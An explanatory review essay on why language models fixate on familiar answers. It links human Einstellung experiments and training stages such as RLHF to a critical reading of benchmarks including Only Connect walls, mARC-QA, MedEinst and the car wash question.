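# Why language models miss non-obvious solutions, and what preference training has to do with it

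## What fixation is and how a language model is trained

A person who wants to wash their car asks a language model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. In sample replies from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Psychologists have long studied this kind of mistake in people. They call it *fixation*, which means staying with a familiar answer or approach when another would be correct or better. In the car wash question, the short distance is a *salient cue*, a prominent detail that suggests an answer. The need to have the car at the car wash is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that the answer must meet. Someone who takes the question to be about distance has adopted a *solution frame*, a way of seeing the problem that determines which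 answers they consider. They then compare only effort and convenience, so walking seems clearly better.

One explanation for such mistakes in language models is their training. Developers train models partly on judgments of which of two answers is better, and the people judging may favour answers that look familiar. Whether this explanation holds depends on what each stage of training rewards and on what it means for a model to "miss" an answer.

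### Fixation in people

The classic experiment is Abraham Luchins's from 1942. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of the problems. In one, jar A holds 21 quarts, jar B holds 127, jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. Filling B, then pouring from it to fill A once and C twice, leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 quarts. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves five problems in a row.

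The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The practised formula still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling jar A and pouring from it to fill jar C once (23 − 3 = 20). The last problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The formula gives 42, which is wrong, but the short method gives the right answer (28 − 3 = 25).

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that most of Luchins's participants kept using the long formula when the short one would have worked. Many then called the final problem insoluble because the long formula didn't solve it. A control group that saw only that problem solved it quickly, so the difficulty came from practice with the long formula. This is the *Einstellung effect*, the form of fixation in which a method that worked before blocks a better one.

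Overlooking a shorter method is different from finding no method at all, and practice affects the two differently. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it. After ten practice problems, nobody did, but everyone solved the problem that only the short method can solve. Success on that problem fell to 75% after 20 practice problems and to 43% after 40. These percentages are rough because each group averaged only thirteen or fourteen students. Still, the ten-problem result is a useful warning for anyone studying language models, because someone who never volunteers the alternative may still find it when the familiar method fails.

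Karl Duncker's candle problem shows fixation on an object's usual use, which he named *functional fixedness*. Participants had to attach a candle to a wall using a book of matches and a box of tacks. The preferred solution is to empty the box and use it as a platform. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) describes Duncker's comparison: people who received the box full of tacks were slower and less likely to use it as a platform than people who received the box and tacks separately. German and Defeyter built a version for children, in which a toy bear needs a box to stand on. In a larger repeat with 100 children, 89% of the seven-year-olds used the box when it was empty, but only 18% did when it was full of other things. Five-year-olds showed no difference (65% and 64%). German and Defeyter favor the explanation that younger children have a looser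 idea of what a box is for and so have less to set aside, which would mean that knowing an object's normal use causes the fixation.

Expertise does not prevent fixation either. Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with a well-known mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and asked for the shortest solution. None of the Candidate Masters, who rank three standard deviations above the average player, found the mate in three. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, all of them found the mate in three. Eye tracking of another group may explain why. The players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the one they already had.

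That is evidence about a human process, in which a first idea steers attention toward whatever fits it. A language model may or may not have a comparable process. Applied to a model, "fixation" means only that the model keeps producing the familiar answer when another would be correct or better.

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, applied the psychologists' terms to language models. The Einstellung effect comes from previous experience, which for a model could mean either the text it trained on or the earlier text in the same conversation. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, emphasize the conversation. A model generates each piece of text from everything that precedes it, so if a list of fitness products begins with a smart device that tracks progress, later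 ideas may drift toward tracking as well. This kind of fixation does not require preference training.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with text prediction. The developer splits a large collection of text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passages about a 50-metre trip continue with walking. The best prediction then gives walking a probability of 95%. The model produced by this stage is called a *base model*.

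So a model can favor the familiar answer before anyone has compared two answers. Deng and colleagues make the related point that each person knows a small and odd sample of what humanity knows, while text prediction fits one model to everyone's pooled writing.

*Post-training* is all the training done after the base model. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers under the same token-by-token penalty. SFT rewards agreement with the example, so an equally good answer that takes another route gets no credit for its quality. If the person who wrote the example overlooked a hidden constraint, training reinforces the oversight.

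*Preference tuning* uses comparisons instead of examples. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

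Both methods reward the raters' approval, which coincides with correctness when the raters notice what matters. A rater who also overlooks the hidden constraint will mark a fluent recommendation to walk as the better answer, and preference tuning will then push the model toward it. A second possible route is *typicality bias*, raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. Deng and colleagues assume that RLHF introduces such a bias into models. However, their experiments compare different prompts on finished models, so they cannot measure what RLHF added to a tendency that the base model may already have had.

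*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. It suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that must pass tests. The model generates several attempts, the program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. An answer's familiarity doesn't affect its mark. But the method can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally, because if every attempt at a problem is wrong, there is no correct one to reinforce.

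### Counting correct answers with pass@k

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers therefore often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance that one sample is correct | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
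|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of two models on a test can flip as *k* grows. Suppose a test has 100 problems. One model solves 50 of them every time and the other 50 never, so it scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@100. Another model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so it scores 10% at pass@1 and nearly 100% at pass@100. Training that turned the second model into the first would make it far more useful to someone who asks once, but would also leave it unable to solve half of the problems.

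*Diversity collapse* is a fall in the variety of a model's answers to one prompt. It is easy to confuse with the loss of correct solutions, but a model that gives the same correct answer a hundred times has no variety and still solves the problem. A drop in pass@k at large *k* is evidence about correctness, because it means the model no longer finds the right answer to some problems, even in many attempts.

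Pass@k can be misleading on questions with few possible answers. Guessing "walk" or "drive" by coin flip reaches 99.9% at pass@10. Even when guessing is very unlikely to work, a model gets credit under pass@k for a correct sample whether or not anyone could have identified it as the correct one.

### Three meanings of "surface reading"

People often complain that models take a question "at its surface reading". That can mean following the question's literal words, following its salient cue, or assuming it asks for what people usually want when they use such words. These can lead to different answers.

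A stranger who asks, "Can you tell me how to get to the station?" usually wants directions, although "yes" would fully answer the literal question of whether you can give them. Raters are right to prefer the directions, and a model that learns from their preference learns something useful.

The literal words of the car wash question state the goal of washing the car, and anyone who takes that goal seriously will drive. The salient cue, the 50 metres, suggests walking. Calling a model "too literal" for recommending walking therefore gets the mistake backwards.

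The usual form of a request can also mislead, separately from any salient cue. Suppose someone asks which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of steel. The literal answer is the feathers, since a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. Steel is the salient cue for weight, and following it leads to the answer "steel". But most people who ask something like this are telling an old riddle in which the two weights are equal, so a person who assumes that version will answer that they weigh the same.

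Often a question does not separate these possibilities. "Should I walk or drive?" is usually a request for advice about distance, so in the car wash case the usual request and the salient cue both point to walking. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the wording, for instance by deleting the distance, which removes the cue but keeps the usual request. The claim that preference tuning rewards the first reading of a question is plainly true, and harmless, in the case of the stranger looking for the station, but it needs evidence in the car wash case.

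### Never sampled, rarely sampled, or rejected

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have been unable to produce the right one. It may also have been able to produce the right answer but unlikely to do so, or it may have produced that answer and then discarded it.

Sampling alone cannot establish that a right answer never occurs. If 100 samples contain no correct answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Researchers can get a better estimate if they have access to the model's probabilities. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probability of "walk" with that of "drive" directly after the car wash question. Six models favoured walking, with average preferences ranging from roughly 9 to 1 to roughly a million to 1. At 9 to 1, someone who asks twenty times should see "drive" about twice, but at a million to 1 they would practically never see it, at least when the model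 has to answer at once without writing out any reasoning.

The difference matters when deciding which training stage caused a failure. Preference tuning could make a common correct answer rare by shifting probability toward the answer that raters like. If the base model already fails to produce the correct answer in thousands of samples, preference tuning cannot have removed it. Comparing the base and tuned models at *k* = 1 would not reveal which of these had happened, since the tuned model can give the same wrong reply in either case.

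When a model considers an answer and rejects it, the text shows signs of this. In one condition of *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), 7 of 20 replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. The scoring matched set phrases, so the count is approximate. Still, further sampling would do little to help with the other five replies, because they already contained the fact that settles the question.

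## Misleading clues in word puzzles and medical questions

To show that a misleading clue caused a wrong answer, an experimenter needs to test the same problem without the clue. Luchins's water-jar experiment used a control group for this. Experiments on language models have had weaker controls, and in most of them it is hard to tell fixation from plain difficulty or missing knowledge.

### The Only Connect walls

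*Only Connect* is a British television quiz. In one round, contestants sort a "wall" of sixteen words into four groups of four and then say what connects each group. Only one sorting is correct, but the writers plant *red herrings*, words that also fit a group they don't belong to. Alavi Naeini and colleagues collected 618 walls from fifteen seasons and watched every episode to record how the contestants did.

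One wall has these words: Jazz, Snow, Ludlow, Heat, Chelsea, Fuji, Madeley, Magic, Wellington, Cameo, Celtics, Gum, Bramley, Thunder, Shrewsbury, Cowboy.

Thunder, Magic, Heat, Celtics and Jazz are all American basketball teams, and Chelsea, Gum, Snow, Cowboy and Wellington are all kinds of boot. Each group has only four places, so a solver who starts with either one can't tell which word to drop without looking at the remaining words. Cameo, Bramley and Fuji are apples, and only Jazz can be the fourth. Ludlow, Madeley and Shrewsbury are towns in Shropshire, and the fourth is Wellington.

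The contestants solved 285 (58%) of the 494 walls that Alavi Naeini and colleagues set aside for testing, and found 71% of the individual groups. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved at most 7 walls and found at most 14% of the groups. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved at most 2 walls. Showing GPT-4 up to ten solved walls as examples made little difference.

The comparison somewhat favours people. Contestants are practised quizzers from the country whose culture the clues draw on, and they learn immediately when a group is right, whereas GPT-4 had to give all four groups at once. Some of GPT-4's failures also had nothing to do with red herrings. In its best run on groups, 6.6% of the groups it gave contained words that weren't on the wall, and 4.4% were in the wrong format.

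Missing knowledge probably caused more errors than red herrings did. Some groups consist of professional snooker players or female DJs from BBC Radio 1. When GPT-4 was given sorted walls and only had to name the connections, it scored 41% to 45% on two measures of how closely its wording matched the official answer. Contestants got about 80% of the connections right. The two scales aren't the same, but a model that can't identify what links four words already grouped together would struggle with or without red herrings.

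### Walls without the red herrings

To test whether the red herrings cause the errors, Alavi Naeini and colleagues built two further sets of walls. For the randomized set, they kept one group from each wall and took the other three from three different walls. The groups are unchanged and require the same knowledge, but nobody chose them to overlap. For the WordNet set, they made new groups of synonyms, such as *gibe, shaft, jibe, barb*, from WordNet, a database of English words.

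| Walls solved, out of 494 | Original | Randomized | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 285 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4, no solved examples | 6 | 59 | 471 |
| GPT-3.5, no solved examples | 0 | 5 | 337 |
| Clustering by word similarity | 1 | 8 | 224 |

Alavi Naeini and colleagues read the rise from left to right as support for their hypothesis that red herrings mislead the models. The WordNet walls are weak support, because a group of synonyms is easier to spot than a group of snooker players. Even a method that doesn't identify what connects the words solved 224 of the WordNet walls (bottom row). It uses E5, a small language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. A standard program then sorts the lists into four clusters of four.

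GPT-4's results on the WordNet walls are also unstable. It solved 471 of them without examples but only 279 after seeing three solved walls. These walls have no planted red herrings, so something other than red herrings must be able to change the score by nearly 200 walls.

The randomized walls are a fairer test because they keep the original groups. GPT-4 found 30% of the groups on them, up from 12%. However, the clustering program improved by a similar factor, from 89 groups to 249 out of 1,976, and it can't fixate on a first idea. It does better because four unrelated groups are easier to tell apart than four groups designed to overlap. If the apples on the wall above were replaced by a group from another episode, Jazz would disappear with them, and anyone would find the basketball teams more easily, however prone to fixation they were.

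Red herrings make the walls harder for models, but that alone doesn't show fixation. Showing it would require checking whether GPT-4's wrong groups were the planted ones, and whether it kept to them even when they left other words without a group. It would also help to know how people do on the randomized walls, since red herrings may hurt them just as much. And GPT-4 solved at most 68 randomized walls, so most of its failures have some other cause.

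In the clustering results, BERT, an older model trained only to predict text, grouped Rembrandt with the Dutch painters on one wall, although it belonged with the toothpaste brands. This is the same kind of error as putting Jazz with the basketball teams. BERT had no preference tuning, so patterns in ordinary text are enough to produce such errors.

### A habit built up inside the prompt

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a *mental set*, another name for the habit behind the Einstellung effect. They put practice problems in the prompt, much as Luchins had his participants practise with the jars, instead of planting false clues.

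Haq and colleagues used twelve sums with a missing number, adapted from an experiment by Marci DeCaro. Six have a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so the answer is 5 + 9 = 14. In the other six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, no number repeats, so the solver has to add up the left side and subtract, which gives 21 − 3 = 18. The researchers put these six long problems first to induce a habit of adding and subtracting. If the models had picked up the habit, they would have kept doing this on the shortcut problems and needed more steps. The researchers also tried the reverse order and each kind of problem on its own.

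Seeing the long problems first didn't have the expected effect and mostly improved accuracy on the shortcut problems. GPT-4o went from two to four correct out of six when it answered directly, and both Llama models went from three to four when told to reason step by step. The only decline was the smaller Llama's, from one correct to none. The number of steps in correct answers stayed the same, at one when the model answered directly and three when it reasoned step by step.

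Haq and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mental sets are present, because the models took three steps where people need one. But the models took three steps even when no long problems came first, so the long problems can't be the cause. The instruction to reason step by step is a much more likely cause.

In any case, a mental set would have been hard to detect with this experiment. The long method also gives the right answer on a shortcut problem, so accuracy doesn't show which method the model used. Step counts don't show it either when the model gives only an answer, because a bare answer counts as one step whichever method the model used.

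Three of the twelve answers in the answer key are also wrong. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, for example, it gives 15 instead of 16. If Haq and colleagues used this key for scoring, a model that solved every sum would get four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the long ones. GPT-4o got exactly those scores in both orders when it reasoned step by step. It may have made no mistakes, which would leave no room for an effect on accuracy. A better experiment would end, as Luchins's did, with a problem that the practised method can't solve.

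### Medical questions that break the textbook pattern

Medical exam questions are full of reliable associations. For example, when a patient on blood thinners becomes drowsy, doctors usually worry about a bleed in the brain. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions modelled on the United States medical licensing exam. In these questions, an association like this leads to the wrong answer.

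Following the textbook pattern leads to wrong answers on these questions for several reasons. Some include a detail that rules out the familiar diagnosis. In others, the reader may be inclined to act on too little information, and 53 of the 100 questions include seeking more as an answer option. Others give a measurement that would be alarming in most patients but has to be judged differently in the patient described. A question went into the set only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical school graduate could reasonably answer it.

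Kim and colleagues printed three questions in full in the preprint of February 2025. In one, a lethargic 40-year-old has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the brain is completely absent. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely, and a recording of his brain's electrical activity (an EEG) lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The options are:

- a CT scan to rule out bleeding in the skull
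- an MRI scan to rule out a stroke
- another EEG
- plasma and vitamin K, which counteract warfarin
- obtaining additional history

A patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed or a stroke, and his EEG shouldn't be expected to be normal. That rules out the first three options. Nothing in the question suggests bleeding anywhere else, so there is no reason to counteract the warfarin, and his lethargy may not be new. The correct answer is to obtain additional history. GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K, explaining that the patient might have a bleed in the skull.

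Another question is about a man who has lived all his life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a pressure of 75/59 and a pulse of 40. The right answer is to try to wake him. GPT-4o recommended norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and dismissed the option of waking him because it might not address the underlying problem. mARC-QA always lists the answer choices, so a model that gets a question wrong has rejected the right answer. These errors are little evidence of whether the model would have produced that answer without seeing it listed.

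The best models in the published version were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. R1 and o1 are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. That training seems to have helped little here, since R1 scored only two points higher than V3, which comes from the same base model.

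Some of the errors are not clearly fixation. One question describes a boy who has no left arm and recently lost part of his right arm. A blood pressure reading from what remains of the right arm is very low, and the answer marked correct is to start fluids. The reply from o1 mentioned the amputation, which is the unusual detail, but recommended measuring again on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is common in medicine, so the familiar pattern may have contributed. But the reply also contains a factual error about equipment, which a model could make without fixation.

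mARC-QA has no matched version of each question, such as one in which the man on warfarin has a brain. Without it, there is no way to count how many errors the familiar pattern caused. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers checked the content of the questions and did not establish that they measure the Einstellung effect. As for the cause, they suspect text prediction, because it makes frequent word sequences more likely. Their scores can't test that explanation or one based on preference tuning, since they didn't compare any model before and after a stage of training.

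### Newer models on medical questions

Much of the same team repeated the test with newer models a year later. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4-Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. That standard is easy to meet because, with only five physicians, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

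The hardest 20 of the 100 questions were those that most of the five physicians answered incorrectly. Over 15 attempts at each, Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11 of them and reliably wrong on 5. DeepSeek-R1 had been reliably right on 9 and wrong on 8. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models have become more flexible and can avoid traps that catch people.

The models may also have seen the questions before. All of them had been publicly available since early 2025, and the two examples that Shidara and colleagues discuss in detail, the missing brain and the forehead cuff, had appeared in the preprint with the answers marked. They report no test for this exposure. They changed each patient's age by a few days between attempts, but that would do little to disguise a question a model already knew. The weaker performance of models without reasoning doesn't settle the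 matter either, because that group included older models such as GPT-4o, which came out before the questions did.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that mARC-QA lacks, using 5,383 pairs of cases. To make the second case in each pair, a language model changed only the key evidence, so that it pointed to a competing diagnosis. A solver falls into the trap if it diagnoses the first case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the second.

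GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it gave the old diagnosis 52% of the time, the new one 29%, and another wrong answer the rest of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the old diagnosis in 61% of altered cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the altered evidence completely.

This is more puzzling given how Chen and colleagues screened the pairs. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, and kept a pair only if at least two of them agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. The judges must therefore have approved, on average, at least two thirds of the new diagnoses in the final set. Yet when the same three models had to diagnose the altered cases themselves, each found the new diagnosis in fewer than 30% of the cases whose originals it had diagnosed correctly.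 The models could often recognize the right answer when it was proposed to them, but seldom produced it themselves. Flawed pairs don't seem to explain the low scores, since four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96% acceptable.

It is less clear whether this is the Einstellung effect. Chen and colleagues chose original cases in which the probabilities of the two diagnoses were within half a percentage point of each other, so the original diagnosis was hardly more familiar than the other. Overlooking the altered evidence is a serious fault in a diagnostician, but it would make a model repeat its answer even without the influence of a familiar pattern.

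Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more susceptible, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest accuracy among the general models but also high trap rates. However, weaker models may fall into the trap less often because they make other mistakes. The small medical model Lingshu-7B repeated the old diagnosis in only 37% of cases, but it found the new one in just 21%, so many of its answers were wrong in some other way.

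The two benchmarks may give different results because the clues in one are much easier to notice than those in the other. A model that reasons about a case even briefly is unlikely to overlook a missing brain, but it could easily miss a single changed symptom in an ordinary patient history. If this explanation is right, the gains on mARC-QA could be real but of limited use in a clinic.

### Word puzzles since GPT-4

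Language models may also have trained on the Only Connect walls and their solutions, because fans publish both online. Alavi Naeini and colleagues thought this was unlikely for GPT-4 because it did so badly, but that argument doesn't apply to any later model that does well.

One remedy is to use puzzles that are too new for the models to have seen. Connections, a daily puzzle in the *New York Times*, has the same format as the walls, with sixteen words and four groups. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) uses 31 of these puzzles from May 2025 onwards, all newer than the Connections puzzles in LiveBench, a public benchmark. Many models without a reasoning mode, or with it turned off, wrote extremely long answers that went through every common category they could list. Such a list won't help much with a group that depends on an uncommon category, although making one is different from fixating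 on a first idea.

More recent results come from *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses a simpler kind of puzzle. Models get three Dutch clues and have to find the one word they share. The format resembles a standard psychological test of creativity in which, for example, *tennis*, *same* and *head* all lead to *match*. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than every other model, and allowing reasoning made a large difference for both GPT-5.6 models tested. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the rise on mARC-QA, because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. Any earlier exposure to the puzzles would be the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the gap by itself.

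However, these puzzles have no planted wrong answers, so they show that reasoning helps a model find a remote connection, but not that it helps a model give up a tempting false one. They also don't provide a 2026 score for sorting sixteen words that include red herrings. To find out whether current models have overcome GPT-4's trouble with the walls, researchers would need puzzles newer than the models, each in a version with the red herrings and a version without. They could also alter a published puzzle so that its known solution becomes wrong, as they do with riddles to check for memorization.

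## The car wash question and other unstated conditions

The car wash question began to spread on 15 February 2026, when a Mastodon user posted the replies of four chat assistants, all of which recommended walking. Unlike the word puzzles and the medical questions, this one needs no specialist knowledge, so an unfamiliar snooker player or drug cannot explain the mistake.

Within four days, Wunderlich had published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose walking, typically reasoning that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Over ten further tries, five models chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes and 33 never did.

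Wunderlich concludes that the correct answer isn't accessible to those 33 models, but a model that recommends driving one time in ten still has a 35% chance of recommending walking ten times in a row.

Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Reasoning may have helped Grok 4.1, which was right eight times with reasoning and never without it.

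Some correct answers were given for reasons that had nothing to do with getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of its ten tries on the grounds that walking burns calories, and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. The smaller Sonar model gave the same argument in every try but always chose walking.

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and only 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models chose driving more often than that over ten tries. Nobody knows how many of the other 28.5% of people overlooked the need to bring the car, pressed a button carelessly or had a reason to walk.

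### Could walking be a reasonable answer?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". A better version of this objection comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out what speakers mean. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, linguists assume that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and informative. *Hey, guess what* (2026) explains that a listener who hears something too trivial to mention may infer that the situation is unusual.

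Someone who has to take their car somewhere doesn't normally ask whether to go on foot. A cooperative listener might therefore look for a situation where the question makes sense, such as the car already being at the car wash.

At least one reply fits the reading that the car is already at the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that the user "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash". But the usual argument for walking, that it saves fuel, doesn't fit this reading. Without a second car, the user couldn't drive there anyway, so walking would save no fuel.

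*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away. With no added instructions, none of 20 replies recommended driving. Jo then added a profile of the user that included the car model, the location and the parking status. If the model's main mistake had been assuming the car was already at the car wash, the profile should have mostly solved the problem, but only 30% of replies recommended driving. A prompt that made the model set out the situation, task, action and result raised the figure to 85% without adding any facts about the car.

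So considering the goal seems to have helped the model more than knowing where the car was. But the improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that the same reasoning prompt, used alone, got 100 correct replies out of 100 from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was also tested inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, and got zero correct replies out of 20 in one and six out of 20 in the other.

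A model could also ask the user what they mean. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, thinks this "would get annoying really quickly". In this case, a model could avoid asking by recommending driving unless the car is already at the car wash.

### Moving the car wash further away

The most careful experiments on the question are in *The Model Says Walk*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. The revised version, subtitled *Measuring Whether LLMs Condition on Hidden Constraints*, tests whether a model's answer changes when the constraint no longer applies.

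The researchers began with seven models whose weights are public: five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They measured each model's preference as

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word as its immediate answer. A positive score favours walking, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of walking by about 2.7.

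They calculated this score with the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. A customer doesn't need to have a car at the coffee shop, so the second set of scores shows how distance alone affects the answer.

If the constraint decided the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. In six of the seven models it started out positive and fell as the distance grew, much like the coffee shop score but lower. Four of the models show the range:

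| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B favours walking 10 metres by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for a car wash. Needing the car lowers the odds a lot, but not nearly enough to change the answer. The model still favours walking when the car wash is one kilometre away.

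The paper describes the constraint as lowering the score by a roughly constant amount. This fits GPT-OSS-20B, whose scores at 10 metres differ by 1.9, close to its average of 2.0, but not Qwen3-8B, whose scores at 10 metres differ by 8.8, almost twice its average. The paper also reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two sets of scores, but scores can correlate strongly even when the gap between them varies. The safer conclusion is that in six models the constraint reduces the preference for walking without overriding it at short distances.

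GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. The researchers attribute this to its weak preference for walking in general, and note that its score still falls as the distance grows. But someone who fully understood the constraint might also become more certain about driving as the distance grew, because distance is another reason to drive. The model's answers to other questions are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. When the user had a flat tyre and needed a new one, GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, it chose driving to the car wash only once in ten tries.

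Most models let other constraints outweigh a tempting cue. When a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models rejected it at every price. When the user had a heavy purchase to carry home, four of six chose correctly at every distance. But the models usually gave too little weight to the need to bring the car.

All these scores describe an immediate answer, so they can't show what a model would do with time to reason.

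### Which conditions do models miss?

*The Model Says Walk* introduces the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday questions, to test how far the problem extends. Each of 14 models answered every question ten times. In 142 of the questions, a hidden constraint conflicts with a tempting cue. The models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time on average.

| Type of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
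|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models, with accuracy ranging from 29% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may be harder because a flat tyre or a closed store is an obvious problem once mentioned, while wanting a clean car doesn't draw attention to how the car will get to the car wash.

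Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue, which varied across three versions of 19 scenarios. In one scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door, about ten minutes away on foot, or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest. A model could improve in this way without noticing the constraint, since two miles is a good reason to drive even when the errand doesn't require a car.

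*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found the same weakness with different questions. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, one of which covers trips where the user must bring an object along. In one example, someone who needs a boat repaired asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. The eight models averaged 40% on this category, tied for the lowest category average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73%, and GPT-4o got every question wrong.

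The category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs of each, but the reported totals of 300 replies per model imply three runs. With three runs, GPT-5.4's gain of 13 percentage points from extended reasoning in this category amounts to two replies out of 15. BrainBench presents the questions as trivially easy for people but has no human scores.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tests more than choices between two options. Its 1,145 tasks are impossible as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and they include numbers that might prompt a calculation. A correct reply points out the problem instead of producing a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this in 54.8% of the tasks. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting tasks that a strong model solved and selected versions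 that it failed.

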